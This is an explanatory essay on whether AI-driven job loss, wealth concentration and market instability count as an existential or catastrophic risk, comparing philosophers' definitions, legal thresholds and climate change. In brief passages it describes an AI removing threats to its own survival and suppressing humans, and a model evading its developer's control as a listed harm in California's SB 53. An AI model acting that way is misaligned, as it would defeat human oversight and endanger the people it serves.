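# AI-driven economic disruption as an existential or catastrophic risk, and its priority beside climate change

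## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

AI-driven economic disruption is a large and fast change in jobs, wages, ownership or financial stability caused by the spread of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and economists treat it as a question of employment and distribution. Researchers who study the worst disasters that could befall humanity also ask whether mass job loss, concentrated wealth and unstable markets could ruin civilisation's prospects or would do severe but lesser harm. They usually compare the risk with climate change, which also works through economies and institutions over decades and raises the same doubt about when grave harm becomes irreversible loss.

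One camp sees AI-driven economic disruption as a severe but ordinary problem. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes redistribution as the answer to mass unemployment. It argues that a wealth tax and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) would limit inequality and keep up demand for the goods that AI produces. The paper quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, who expects massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits but says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." If he is right, legislatures could remedy the problem, though the politics may be hard.

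Others think AI-driven economic disruption could lead to harm that no legislature could reverse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out a comparison with states that live off oil or minerals. Rulers of such states depend less on an educated and productive population, so they have less reason to provide schools, infrastructure or individual freedom. AI could extend this problem to every industry, because owners of capital could rent AI workers and produce wealth without human labour. Those who hold this view fear for the survival of democratic society, and some argue that people who lost their bargaining power this way would never regain it.

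Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, takes neither side. In a conversation with Andy Fitch about his book *The Precipice*, he listed mass unemployment from AI among the conditions that may pose no existential risk by themselves but make other disasters more likely.

Part of the disagreement concerns speed. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces speakers' chains of reasoning about AI risk. Five speakers argue that AI will hit jobs and skills faster than schools, retraining schemes and governments can adapt, and their arguments end with economic shocks and displaced workers who have nowhere to go. Only one speaker continues to political breakdown, arguing that once a typical worker's labour is worth too little, people lose their stake in the system, and revolution or authoritarian control follows. The longer chain needs more evidence at each link. *How Could AI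 Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which includes economic disruption among the channels of civilisational harm, makes the same distinction in general terms, stating that evidence that a mechanism causes harm is not yet evidence that the harm could reach a permanent endpoint.

### Existential catastrophe and its neighbours

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. A danger is global if it affects all of humankind. It is endurable if people can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or destroy a very large part of what it could ever achieve. An existential catastrophe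 is the outcome itself, rather than the chance of it.

Bostrom's examples of global but endurable dangers include major world recessions and moderate global warming. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable, since a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would fall into the same class. His classification of recessions does not settle the present dispute, because a recession is a temporary fall in output, and the worry about AI extends to an economy that might grow quickly while most people lose their place in it. The same paper also lists a runaway greenhouse effect, a more extreme form of warming, among the possible causes of extinction.

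Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into three kinds: human extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form. He described to Fitch a ruined planet on which people remain foragers for ever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can overthrow. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds a climate example. Extreme warming could permanently and massively cut the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction come any sooner.

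Several neighbouring terms mark harms that fall short of this, or that lead towards it.

- A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage to human well-being across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. Its lower edge is vague, and researchers and lawmakers have proposed various numerical and legal thresholds for it.
- Social collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of the institutions that supply order, food, energy and trade to a large population. It can happen in one country or in all of them.
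- Unrecoverable collapse is a worldwide social collapse from which civilisation never rebuilds. Of the two kinds of collapse, only this one is an existential catastrophe.
- An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. Ord's leading example is war between great powers.

Much of the argument over these categories takes place in macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale actions and events most affect humanity's long-term future. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* worked on it at Oxford until the institute closed. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that probably no more than dozens of people do dedicated work of this kind on AI. The guide's reading list includes work on gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people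 lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

Many macrostrategy researchers are longtermists. The philosopher William MacAskill's *'Longtermism'* (2019) informally defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it is *the* key priority. The moral premise, as stated in Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley's *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, is that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. This leaves room for other duties, and 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* expressly rejects the idea that only future generations matter.

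### Why permanence carries so much weight

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

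Counting deaths gives the opposite answer. In a world of eight billion people, the first war kills about 7.9 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. Parfit considers the second war so much worse because it also prevents all the lives that would have come later.

Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are still to come. Cutting the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10⁸, or a hundred million, lives in expectation (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). The result depends heavily on how many future lives are assumed. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare long-term projects with anti-malarial bednets, which save about 0.025 lives for every $100. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future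 lives, $100 spent on further asteroid detection adds 300,000 lives. On their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴, it adds 0.00003, far fewer than bednets save.

Large numbers alone would not make permanence special, because the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill call the idea that effects fade the washing-out hypothesis, and accept that it holds for many decisions. They make an exception for persistent states, which are conditions that will probably last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, and lasting rule by an artificial superintelligence is another. In economics, a slump that ends within ten years mostly washes out unless it tips the world into a worse persistent state, while an irreversible loss of political power does not wash out.

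People who judge harm by deaths and suffering among those now living have no reason to accept that ranking. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction is on a person-affecting view, roughly the view that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Views that strongly prioritize reducing suffering over increasing happiness are also less likely to rate extinction as a great loss. But she expects even people with such views to count some outcomes as existential catastrophes, such as a permanent technological tyranny. Permanent economic disruption, unlike an asteroid strike that caused extinction, would leave billions of people alive to suffer from it.

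Concern for permanence also doesn't require adding up future lives. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases this concern on loyalty to the human future as a shared project of justice, knowledge and art. On that view, the loss is the interruption of the project itself, and a very large future population adds little to the case for concern.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

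The first claim is that AI as a whole is an existential risk. In the familiar example, which Greaves and MacAskill describe, an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, seeks resources, removes threats to its own survival, and eliminates or permanently suppresses human beings, all of which could happen without prior job losses.

A different claim is that AI's economic effects are themselves an existential risk. An example can be drawn from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). If developers can multiply AI workers faster than anyone can build factories and infrastructure, labour becomes abundant and wages could fall below subsistence, even as the economy grows by 25% a year or more and the owners of capital collect the gains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the further worry that such wealth would spill over into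 physical assets and price out poorer buyers. These are models and expectations of how people might lose income. For this to become an existential catastrophe, their economic exclusion would also have to be permanent and destroy most of the future's potential value.

The final claim is that AI's economic effects make other existential risks more likely. Ord gave Fitch the example of governments that can no longer find work for their citizens or support people without wages. Distressed nations might then turn to radical policies and new ideologies, as some did in the twentieth century, and a world under that strain would be less able to deal with other threats. Ord estimated roughly that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of this century's existential risk, but he gave no such figure for unemployment.

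A risk factor's contribution to the probability of catastrophe depends on how likely the factor is to occur and how much it would raise that probability if it did. Suppose, for illustration, that extreme disruption has a 30% chance of happening and would raise the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Its contribution is then 0.3 percentage points. A critic can dispute either number, but evidence about job losses is relevant only to the first.

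Ord can accept the first and third claims without the second, because he treats AI with goals hostile to ours as a direct threat and mass unemployment as a risk factor. A survey in which experts estimate the probability of extinction from AI is therefore no evidence about AI's effects on wages. Ord also considers climate change more important as a risk factor than as a direct cause of existential catastrophe. Comparing all of AI risk with only the direct effects of warming would therefore not show that AI's *economic* effects deserve priority.

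### Four test cases

Four invented cases show how to apply the distinctions. Their numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, and the spread of AI is assumed to be the cause in each case.

| Case | What happens | Place under the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard transition | Unemployment of 10 to 15% in rich countries for five years, while world output grows | Severe harm, concentrated in rich countries |
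| World depression | World output falls 15% and stays below its old level for a decade | Global catastrophe with recovery |
| Global collapse | Most states stop functioning and over 10% of humanity dies | Global catastrophe; existential only if civilisation never rebuilds |
| Lasting exclusion | Output is high, but most people permanently lose economic and political leverage | Possibly existential, with no collapse at all |

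A hard transition and a world depression could each be a risk factor, but neither is itself an existential catastrophe, because people recover from both.

A global collapse would kill more than 800 million people at today's population, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors or their descendants rebuilt. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom argues that one might expect civilisation to recover even from a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why recovery would fail.

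Lasting exclusion is the hardest to classify. Bostrom has a category for futures that reach advanced technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Lasting exclusion is irremediable by definition, since this means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw. Dismally means that the future realises only a small part of its potential value. It is unclear whether lasting exclusion meets this condition, because a ruling minority might keep everyone else in comfort or in misery. People living under such exclusion would also struggle to tell whether it was permanent. Greaves makes this point about a global dictatorship, which can look permanent just after the takeover but turn out to be short-lived.

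The two moral outlooks can rank these cases in opposite orders. Someone who counts deaths among the living will judge global collapse far worse than an exclusion that kills nobody. A longtermist may well judge the exclusion worse if civilisation rebuilds after the collapse, while the exclusion lasts and destroys most of the future's value.

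## Thresholds that separate severe, catastrophic and existential harm

Researchers, legislators and AI companies have all tried to define catastrophic harm, and their thresholds differ by factors of many thousands. Most are based on deaths or financial losses. Others depend on whether a government could cope or whether the damage could ever be undone. Mass unemployment caused by AI would qualify as a catastrophe under some of these definitions but could not qualify under others.

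### Bostrom's grids

In 2002, Bostrom classified dangers in a six-cell grid by scope (how many people a danger threatens) and intensity (how badly). He gave examples for five of the cells and reserved the sixth for existential risk.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

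A recession in one country is his example of a local, endurable harm. If it spread to every country, the harm would be global but still endurable. An AI-driven slump therefore does not become existential just by affecting more countries or putting more people out of work.

Bostrom's examples of terminal harm include a life sentence in prison and the permanent enslavement of a people. Lasting exclusion might likewise be terminal for most people alive without killing any of them. But his definition of existential risk concerns the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life as a whole. If a small ruling group built a flourishing civilisation above a powerless majority, the outcome could be terminal for nearly everyone and still leave much of that potential intact. Lasting exclusion could therefore count as existential on the grid but not under the definition, although both come from the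 same paper.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom classified harms more finely and counted time as part of scope. Harms can be personal, local, global, trans-generational or pan-generational. Trans-generational harms affect humanity for numerous generations, and pan-generational harms affect all or almost all future generations. Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and a crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing.

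Under the 2002 definitions, a depression that ruined a billion lives and then ended had to count as "endurable", because humanity as a whole would recover. In the later grid, it can be crushing for its victims and global in scope, and it falls short of existential only because later generations escape it. The grid also makes lasting exclusion easier to classify. The harm would be trans-generational if people regained their influence after three centuries, and existential only if nearly every later generation inherited it.

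*A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, criticises the severity scale for treating imperceptible and endurable harms as alternatives, since an imperceptible harm is an endurable one that people barely notice. This criticism seems right, but it affects only the mild end of the scale, and nobody in this dispute expects the loss of millions of jobs to go unnoticed.

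Both grids grade outcomes by size. Bostrom treated probability as a separate dimension and added that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if human action can change its probability. A government therefore cannot tell from a risk's place in the existential cell how likely the outcome is or whether spending would prevent it.

### Counting deaths and dollars

Neither grid contains numbers, but Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković offered some in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection they edited. On the book's website, the Future of Humanity Institute requires serious damage on a global scale. A disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region escaped unharmed. The editors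 saw no need to set a precise cut-off between these levels.

Later readers have sometimes treated the upper point as the cut-off. Seth Baum (2009) reported in his review of the book that the editors define global catastrophes as events causing at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages. The website's wording supports a weaker claim, that 10 million deaths are enough and fewer might be. The editors deliberately left open a range that spans a factor of a thousand in deaths or damages, and a disaster that killed two million people would fall within it.

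The upper mark refers to economic loss and does not require physical destruction, so a recession could in principle reach it. The 2020 recession shows how much depends on how the loss is measured. World output was about $88 trillion in 2019 and fell by about 3% the next year, a drop of some $2.6 trillion, which is well short of the mark. The loss is larger when measured against expected output. If output would otherwise have grown by 3%, the gap in 2020 was about 6%, or $5.3 trillion. If half of that gap persisted through each of the next two years, the total comes to about $10.6 trillion.

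The 2020 recession meets the dollar threshold if losses are counted over three years against the expected path of output, but not if they are counted over one year against the previous level. The pandemic that caused it would qualify anyway, because the usual estimates of excess deaths exceed ten million. A purely economic shock of the same depth could qualify only on the dollar figure.

Without a time limit, the $10 trillion threshold would count even small, lasting losses as catastrophes. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a lasting shortfall of 1% costs $1.2 trillion annually and passes $10 trillion in a little over eight years. Few people would call a 1% shortfall a catastrophe. Growth and inflation have also made the threshold easier to reach. In 2008, $10 trillion was about 16% of annual world output, and today it is about 8%. Keeping the 2008 proportion would raise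 the threshold to about $19 trillion.

Researchers who count only deaths use much higher thresholds. Forecasting tournaments commonly define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which is 800 million people in a world of eight billion. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger set a higher threshold in their 2018 classification of risks by scope and severity. As Goff (2025) summarises it, a global catastrophic risk on their scale would kill at least a billion people, or one in eight, though it need not be existential on its own. That threshold is a hundred times the 2008 figure.

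Economic disruption can reach these higher thresholds only if it kills people, through famine, disease or war. A low forecast under the one-tenth definition therefore doesn't rule out a depression caused by AI.

### Definitions in American law and security policy

Congress set no numerical thresholds for catastrophic or existential risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires federal officials to assess these risks and report on them every ten years. Under the definitions now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

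The statute defines existential risk much more narrowly than Bostrom does. Its definition leaves out a permanent dictatorship, a collapse from which scattered survivors never rebuild, and lasting exclusion. All three could still be global catastrophes under the statute, since each would arguably set civilisation back. American officials and longtermist philosophers can therefore disagree about whether an outcome that people survive is existential.

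The statute's examples of global catastrophic and existential threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, threats from emerging technologies, and "sudden and severe changes to the climate". The list omits economic collapse, but it is only illustrative. The climate example specifies sudden change, so gradual warming fits it about as badly as a gradual loss of jobs would.

The same law has a domestic category, the catastrophic incident, which does cover the economy. The definition, as reproduced online in Counsel Stack's *6 U.S.C. § 821*, begins with any natural or man-made disaster that results in extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption to the economy, national morale or the working of government. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) shows that an early draft was much stricter. The draft required the destruction,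 damage or interruption of several levels of critical infrastructure, but a Senate committee replaced that text with the broader definition.

The effects of mass unemployment could meet the wider test, and the law allows for an incident with a sustained national impact over a prolonged period. It is less clear whether a slow change in the labour market counts as a "disaster" or an "incident". Congress included the Treasury Secretary among the officials it told to coordinate the assessment. The committee's bill had also named the chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, but the enacted law leaves the chair off the list.

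*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, instead ranks crises by a state's relative ability to respond. Emergencies call for a local response, disasters for a regional one, and catastrophes for one from the highest levels of the state. A catastrophe's effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and it causes large losses of life or "economic vitality". An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state's ability to respond and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

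Economic harm clearly counts here, and CNAS lists financial meltdowns caused by AI trading among the possible catastrophes. Because the test depends on the response, the same rise in unemployment could be catastrophic in one country but manageable in another with generous benefits and competent officials. CNAS also warns that AI tools can weaken a state's ability to cope by degrading the information its public relies on. A government might then fail at a level of unemployment it would once have survived.

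The test works poorly for lasting exclusion because it is based only on whether the state can repair the damage, on the assumption that it wants to. A government that no longer depended on its people's labour or taxes might not want to restore their influence, even if it had not been overwhelmed and was able to do so.

### Thresholds in AI laws and company rules

The thresholds with legal force for AI developers are far lower than any of these. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially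 contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
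- evades the control of its developer or user.

Job loss would not meet SB 53's conditions, even if lost wages counted toward the dollar threshold. A lawyer might argue that they count as property, because the law's definition includes intangible property. If 20,000 people each lost a salary of $50,000, they would lose $1 billion in a year. The claim would still fail, because layoffs across many firms are not a single incident, and a company that lawfully replaces its staff with AI has done none of the three things on the law's list. A stock-market crash would not count either, because the law expressly excludes the loss of value of equity (shares in companies).

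An earlier draft used the broader phrase "rights in money or property", with thresholds of 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even that version concerned particular incidents. Routine review is also unlikely to widen the definition. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on updating the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but "catastrophic risk" is not among them.

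New York now uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally used the term "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarised as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. An amending bill in the New York State Senate replaced this with California's figures of more than 50 people or $1 billion from a single incident. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

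A disaster with 10,000 deaths, two hundred times California's figure, would still be too small to count as a catastrophe under Bostrom and Ćirković's definition. The low threshold suits these laws, which are meant to make developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents early. But an AI system can cause a legal "catastrophe" that existential-risk researchers would not call one. Neither statute would count a world depression caused by lawful automation as a catastrophe.

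OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards, sets a higher threshold than the two states do. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Lost wages might count, because "economic damage" is broader than "property". A loss of $200 billion, which would be enough, is less than 0.2% of a year's world output. However, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the harm would be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Job losses that build up over years, and that a government could offset with benefits or retraining, do not meet that condition. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

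### The four test cases

The table applies each standard to the four cases, taking world output as $120 trillion a year and world population as eight billion.

| Standard | Hard transition | World depression | Global collapse | Lasting exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion of economic loss | No on world output; possibly on lost wages | Yes, $18 trillion in a year at the 15% fall | Yes | No, because output is high |
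| 10 million deaths | No | Only through indirect deaths | Yes, over 800 million | No |
| A tenth of humanity dead | No | No | Yes | No |
| A billion dead | No | No | Only if more than one person in eight dies | No |
| US law: global catastrophic risk | Unlikely | Probably | Yes | Arguably |
| Catastrophe by state response | Depends on the government | Probably | Yes | No clear place |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No, if lawful automation caused it | Only damage traceable to a listed incident | No |
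| OpenAI's severe harm | Large enough, but gradual and open to remedy | Large enough, but open to remedy | Yes, if fast or irreversible | Irreversible, but with no measured loss |
| Existential catastrophe | No | No | Only if civilisation never rebuilds | Possibly |

Whether the hard transition reaches the $10 trillion mark depends on whose losses count. Suppose that rich countries have 600 million workers, that unemployment rises from 5% to between 10 and 15%, and that each extra person out of work loses $50,000 a year. Between 30 and 60 million people would then lose a combined $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year, or $7.5 trillion to $15 trillion over five years. But world output grows throughout, so measuring total output would show no loss. The $10 trillion mark was written with pandemics in mind, where nearly everyone becomes poorer, and it doesn't cover how to count losses when AI moves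 income from workers to the owners of capital.

The world depression is a clearer case. At its lowest point, annual output is down by $18 trillion, and losses at that rate would pass the 2008 threshold in about seven months. If the shortfall then shrank steadily to zero over ten years, the total loss would be about $90 trillion. That exceeds the threshold even after adjusting for growth in the world economy, and the objection that dollar thresholds include ordinary recessions is weaker for a loss of that size.

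Definitions based on death counts can classify even an enormous disaster, such as a global collapse, differently. A collapse that killed 801 million people would be a catastrophe under the one-tenth definition that forecasters use, but not on Turchin and Denkenberger's scale. None of these death thresholds can determine whether the collapse is existential.

Lasting exclusion may be existential even though it meets none of the death or dollar thresholds in the table. Nobody has to die, output is high, and average incomes might even rise if the rulers shared some of the wealth. Those thresholds measure damage over some period, usually a few years, whereas the existential test concerns what remains possible afterwards, so existential harm is not simply a worse grade of catastrophic harm.

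Officials can count deaths and estimate lost output within months of a disaster, but they cannot tell at the time whether a loss is permanent, as in Greaves's example of a global dictatorship. A monitoring system based on death and dollar thresholds would give no warning of lasting exclusion, but the existential definition could not replace those thresholds because it gives officials nothing definite to measure.

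### Whether the existential bar is too high

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high". In its view, his typology ranks events that would cause mass suffering across the planet lower merely because humanity would survive them. A decade-long world depression would rank lower for this reason, as would a global collapse followed by recovery.

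Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers not only extinction but also a permanent and drastic loss of potential among people who survive, so unending mass suffering could qualify. Part of the complaint therefore rests on too narrow a reading, because the chapter describes the excluded risks as those that cause mass suffering without leading to extinction. Bostrom also wrote that a disaster humanity survives may be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups.

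The objection is stronger against the comparison Bostrom draws from the grid. He wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Readers who care most about people now living need not adopt that perspective, and correcting the definition would not persuade them to.

The dispute matters most when institutions use the word "existential" to decide what deserves attention. A foundation that funded only work on existential risks would have no reason to prepare for a world depression, however many lives it ruined, unless the depression made an existential catastrophe more likely. A finance ministry has reason to prepare either way, because preventing a depression is already its job.

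## How existential-risk researchers classify social collapse

Bostrom and Ord call a collapse "existential" only if civilisation never recovers from it, but they classify such collapses differently. Other researchers would start with the weaknesses that let a society collapse, and some of them reject the idea of lost potential that both classifications depend on.

### Bostrom's four classes and Ord's three

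In his 2013 paper, Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by how they affect humanity's progress towards technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, describe this as the stage at which economic productivity and control over nature are as high as is feasible. The four classes are:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses again and again, or levels off.
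- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

A permanent collapse caused by mass job loss would normally count as permanent stagnation. It would count as extinction if the survivors died out, and as subsequent ruination if it struck a civilisation that was already mature. These labels don't depend on the cause, so a collapse that began with a war would be classified the same way.

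*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) divided humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity (a future in which technology has transformed human biology). The 2013 list groups recurrent collapse and plateau together as forms of stagnation, which makes sense if the main concern is whether humanity ever reaches maturity.

Ord's three types (extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia) describe the condition humanity ends up in and do not mention technological maturity, so they match Bostrom's classes only roughly. Cremer and Kemp understand Ord's collapse as a permanent return to life without agriculture. On that reading, a world of farmers who never industrialised again would not count as collapse, although Bostrom would class it as permanent stagnation. It might still be existential under Ord's general definition, the destruction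 of humanity's long-term potential.

### Why recovery counts for more than deaths

If a collapse killed 99.9% of a population of eight billion, the eight million survivors would still outnumber the human population of 10,000 years ago, which Bostrom puts at about five million. If their descendants took 5,000 years to rebuild, the collapse would be the worst disaster in history but not an existential catastrophe on either scheme. A collapse that killed far fewer people would be an existential catastrophe if it left everyone permanently at subsistence level. Past collapses are only a partial guide to whether survivors would rebuild.

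Bostrom's technological completion conjecture shows the reasoning behind this ranking most clearly. It holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. On this view, a collapse followed by recovery would delay those capabilities, and a collapse would change which ones humanity obtains only if it ended development permanently.

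The conjecture covers what people will be able to do, and Bostrom adds that having a capability does not determine how people use it. That may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the surrounding laws and culture. A civilisation that rebuilt under warlords might use its recovered technology to keep most people in servitude. The collapse would then have led to a flawed realisation despite full material recovery. Recovery here therefore has to include the prospects for a good future as well as output and population.

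Greaves favours defining an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 90% or 50%. This definition allows for the difficulty of telling at the time whether a loss is permanent. She imagines a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, and argues that the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe.

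The same test applies to collapse, assuming that a rebuilt civilisation would have all the value of the old one and a failed recovery would leave none. A collapse with a 1% chance of recovery destroys 99% of expected value and counts as existential under both the 50% and 90% thresholds. With a 30% chance of recovery, the loss is 70%, which meets only the 50% threshold. With an 80% chance, the loss is 20%, which meets neither.

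This creates an exception to the rule that a collapse followed by recovery is not existential. If civilisation recovered against odds of a hundred to one, Greaves would say that an existential catastrophe had occurred, followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an equally large change for the better. Unless recovery had been that unlikely, none of the three authors would classify a collapse followed by recovery as existential.

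### Measuring a depression as a risk factor

Ord measures the contribution of a risk factor, such as a world depression, as the difference between two probabilities:

*Contribution = Pr(existential catastrophe, with the factor at its present level) − Pr(existential catastrophe, with the factor at its lowest achievable level)*

To illustrate the formula with assumed numbers, suppose that a world depression has a 20% chance of happening this century, and that other existential risks add up to 10% without a depression and 12% with one. The probability of existential catastrophe is then 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 10%, or 10.4%. If governments could remove all chance of a depression, the probability would be 10%, so the risk of a depression contributes 0.4 percentage points.

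The phrase "lowest achievable" matters because governments have never abolished depressions. If they could only cut the chance of one from 20% to 5%, the lower probability would be 10.1% and the contribution would shrink to 0.3 points. The formula measures how much of the danger people could remove, which is more useful for setting priorities than the total harm.

The contribution can also be negative. A depression might reduce funding for AI companies and slow the development of dangerous systems. If it lowered other existential risks from 10% to 9%, its contribution would be minus 0.2 percentage points, and preventing it would make an existential catastrophe slightly more likely. Anyone who calls mass unemployment a risk factor therefore has to argue that it raises other risks more than it lowers them.

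Ord puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He attributes a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war, which is more than most of the specific dangers he examines contribute. These figures are personal judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude".

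Contributions from different factors cannot simply be added. If a depression led to a great-power war, which led to extinction, preventing either the depression or the war would have prevented the extinction, so the formula counts it under both. A list that gave 0.4 points to depression and 1.7 to war could therefore include some of the same catastrophes twice. This overlap is a particular problem for economic disruption, because in almost every case unemployment would lead to extinction only by contributing to some other danger. The same problem arises when climate change is treated as a risk factor, as Ord does.

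### Starting from a society's weaknesses

The schemes above classify outcomes, and researchers who use them have tended to look for single events that could bring those outcomes about. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, accept Bostrom's description of the outcomes to avoid but think this search for causes is too narrow. They borrow an equation from disaster studies:

*Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure*

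A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in a social, political, economic or legal system that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is how much the hazard and the weakness come into contact. An earthquake is dangerous only if buildings and institutions cannot withstand it (vulnerability) and are in an earthquake zone (exposure).

For AI, the hazard might be a sudden fall in the price of work that machines can do. A country would be vulnerable if its workers lost health insurance along with their jobs, or if its government relied on wage taxes. Its exposure would depend on how many people did the affected work. Two countries could therefore adopt the same AI systems at the same speed and suffer very different harm. Liu and colleagues use the equation to organise their thinking and attach no numbers to it, so it cannot by itself measure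 any of these risks.

Liu and colleagues' most contested argument is that even minor shocks could set off a chain of failures that ends in an existential outcome, if a society's weaknesses are severe enough. They quote the historian Niall Ferguson's comparison with a sandcastle that collapses when someone adds one more grain. They call such slow and complicated paths to existential outcomes "boring apocalypses". Kasirzadeh similarly hypothesizes that many smaller AI harms could end in unrecoverable collapse.

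Liu and colleagues include unemployment through automation among their examples. They say that it does not lead directly to catastrophe, but that together with cyberattacks, computer-driven propaganda and geopolitical disruption, it might make the public anxious about technology and distrustful of regulators. Governments might then pass rushed and harmful regulation, or cooperate so badly that they could no longer manage the dangers of AI, synthetic biology or climate change. Ord would call this a risk factor, and the two approaches differ here more in emphasis than in substance.

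Whether people emphasize hazards or vulnerability affects which policies they favor. Those who think mainly about hazards will try to slow or redirect AI, while those who think about vulnerability will also want stronger unemployment insurance and more trusted public institutions, which would help in many other emergencies. Liu and colleagues concede that such measures could create new weaknesses, and that a more complex picture of risk makes it harder to formulate a response.

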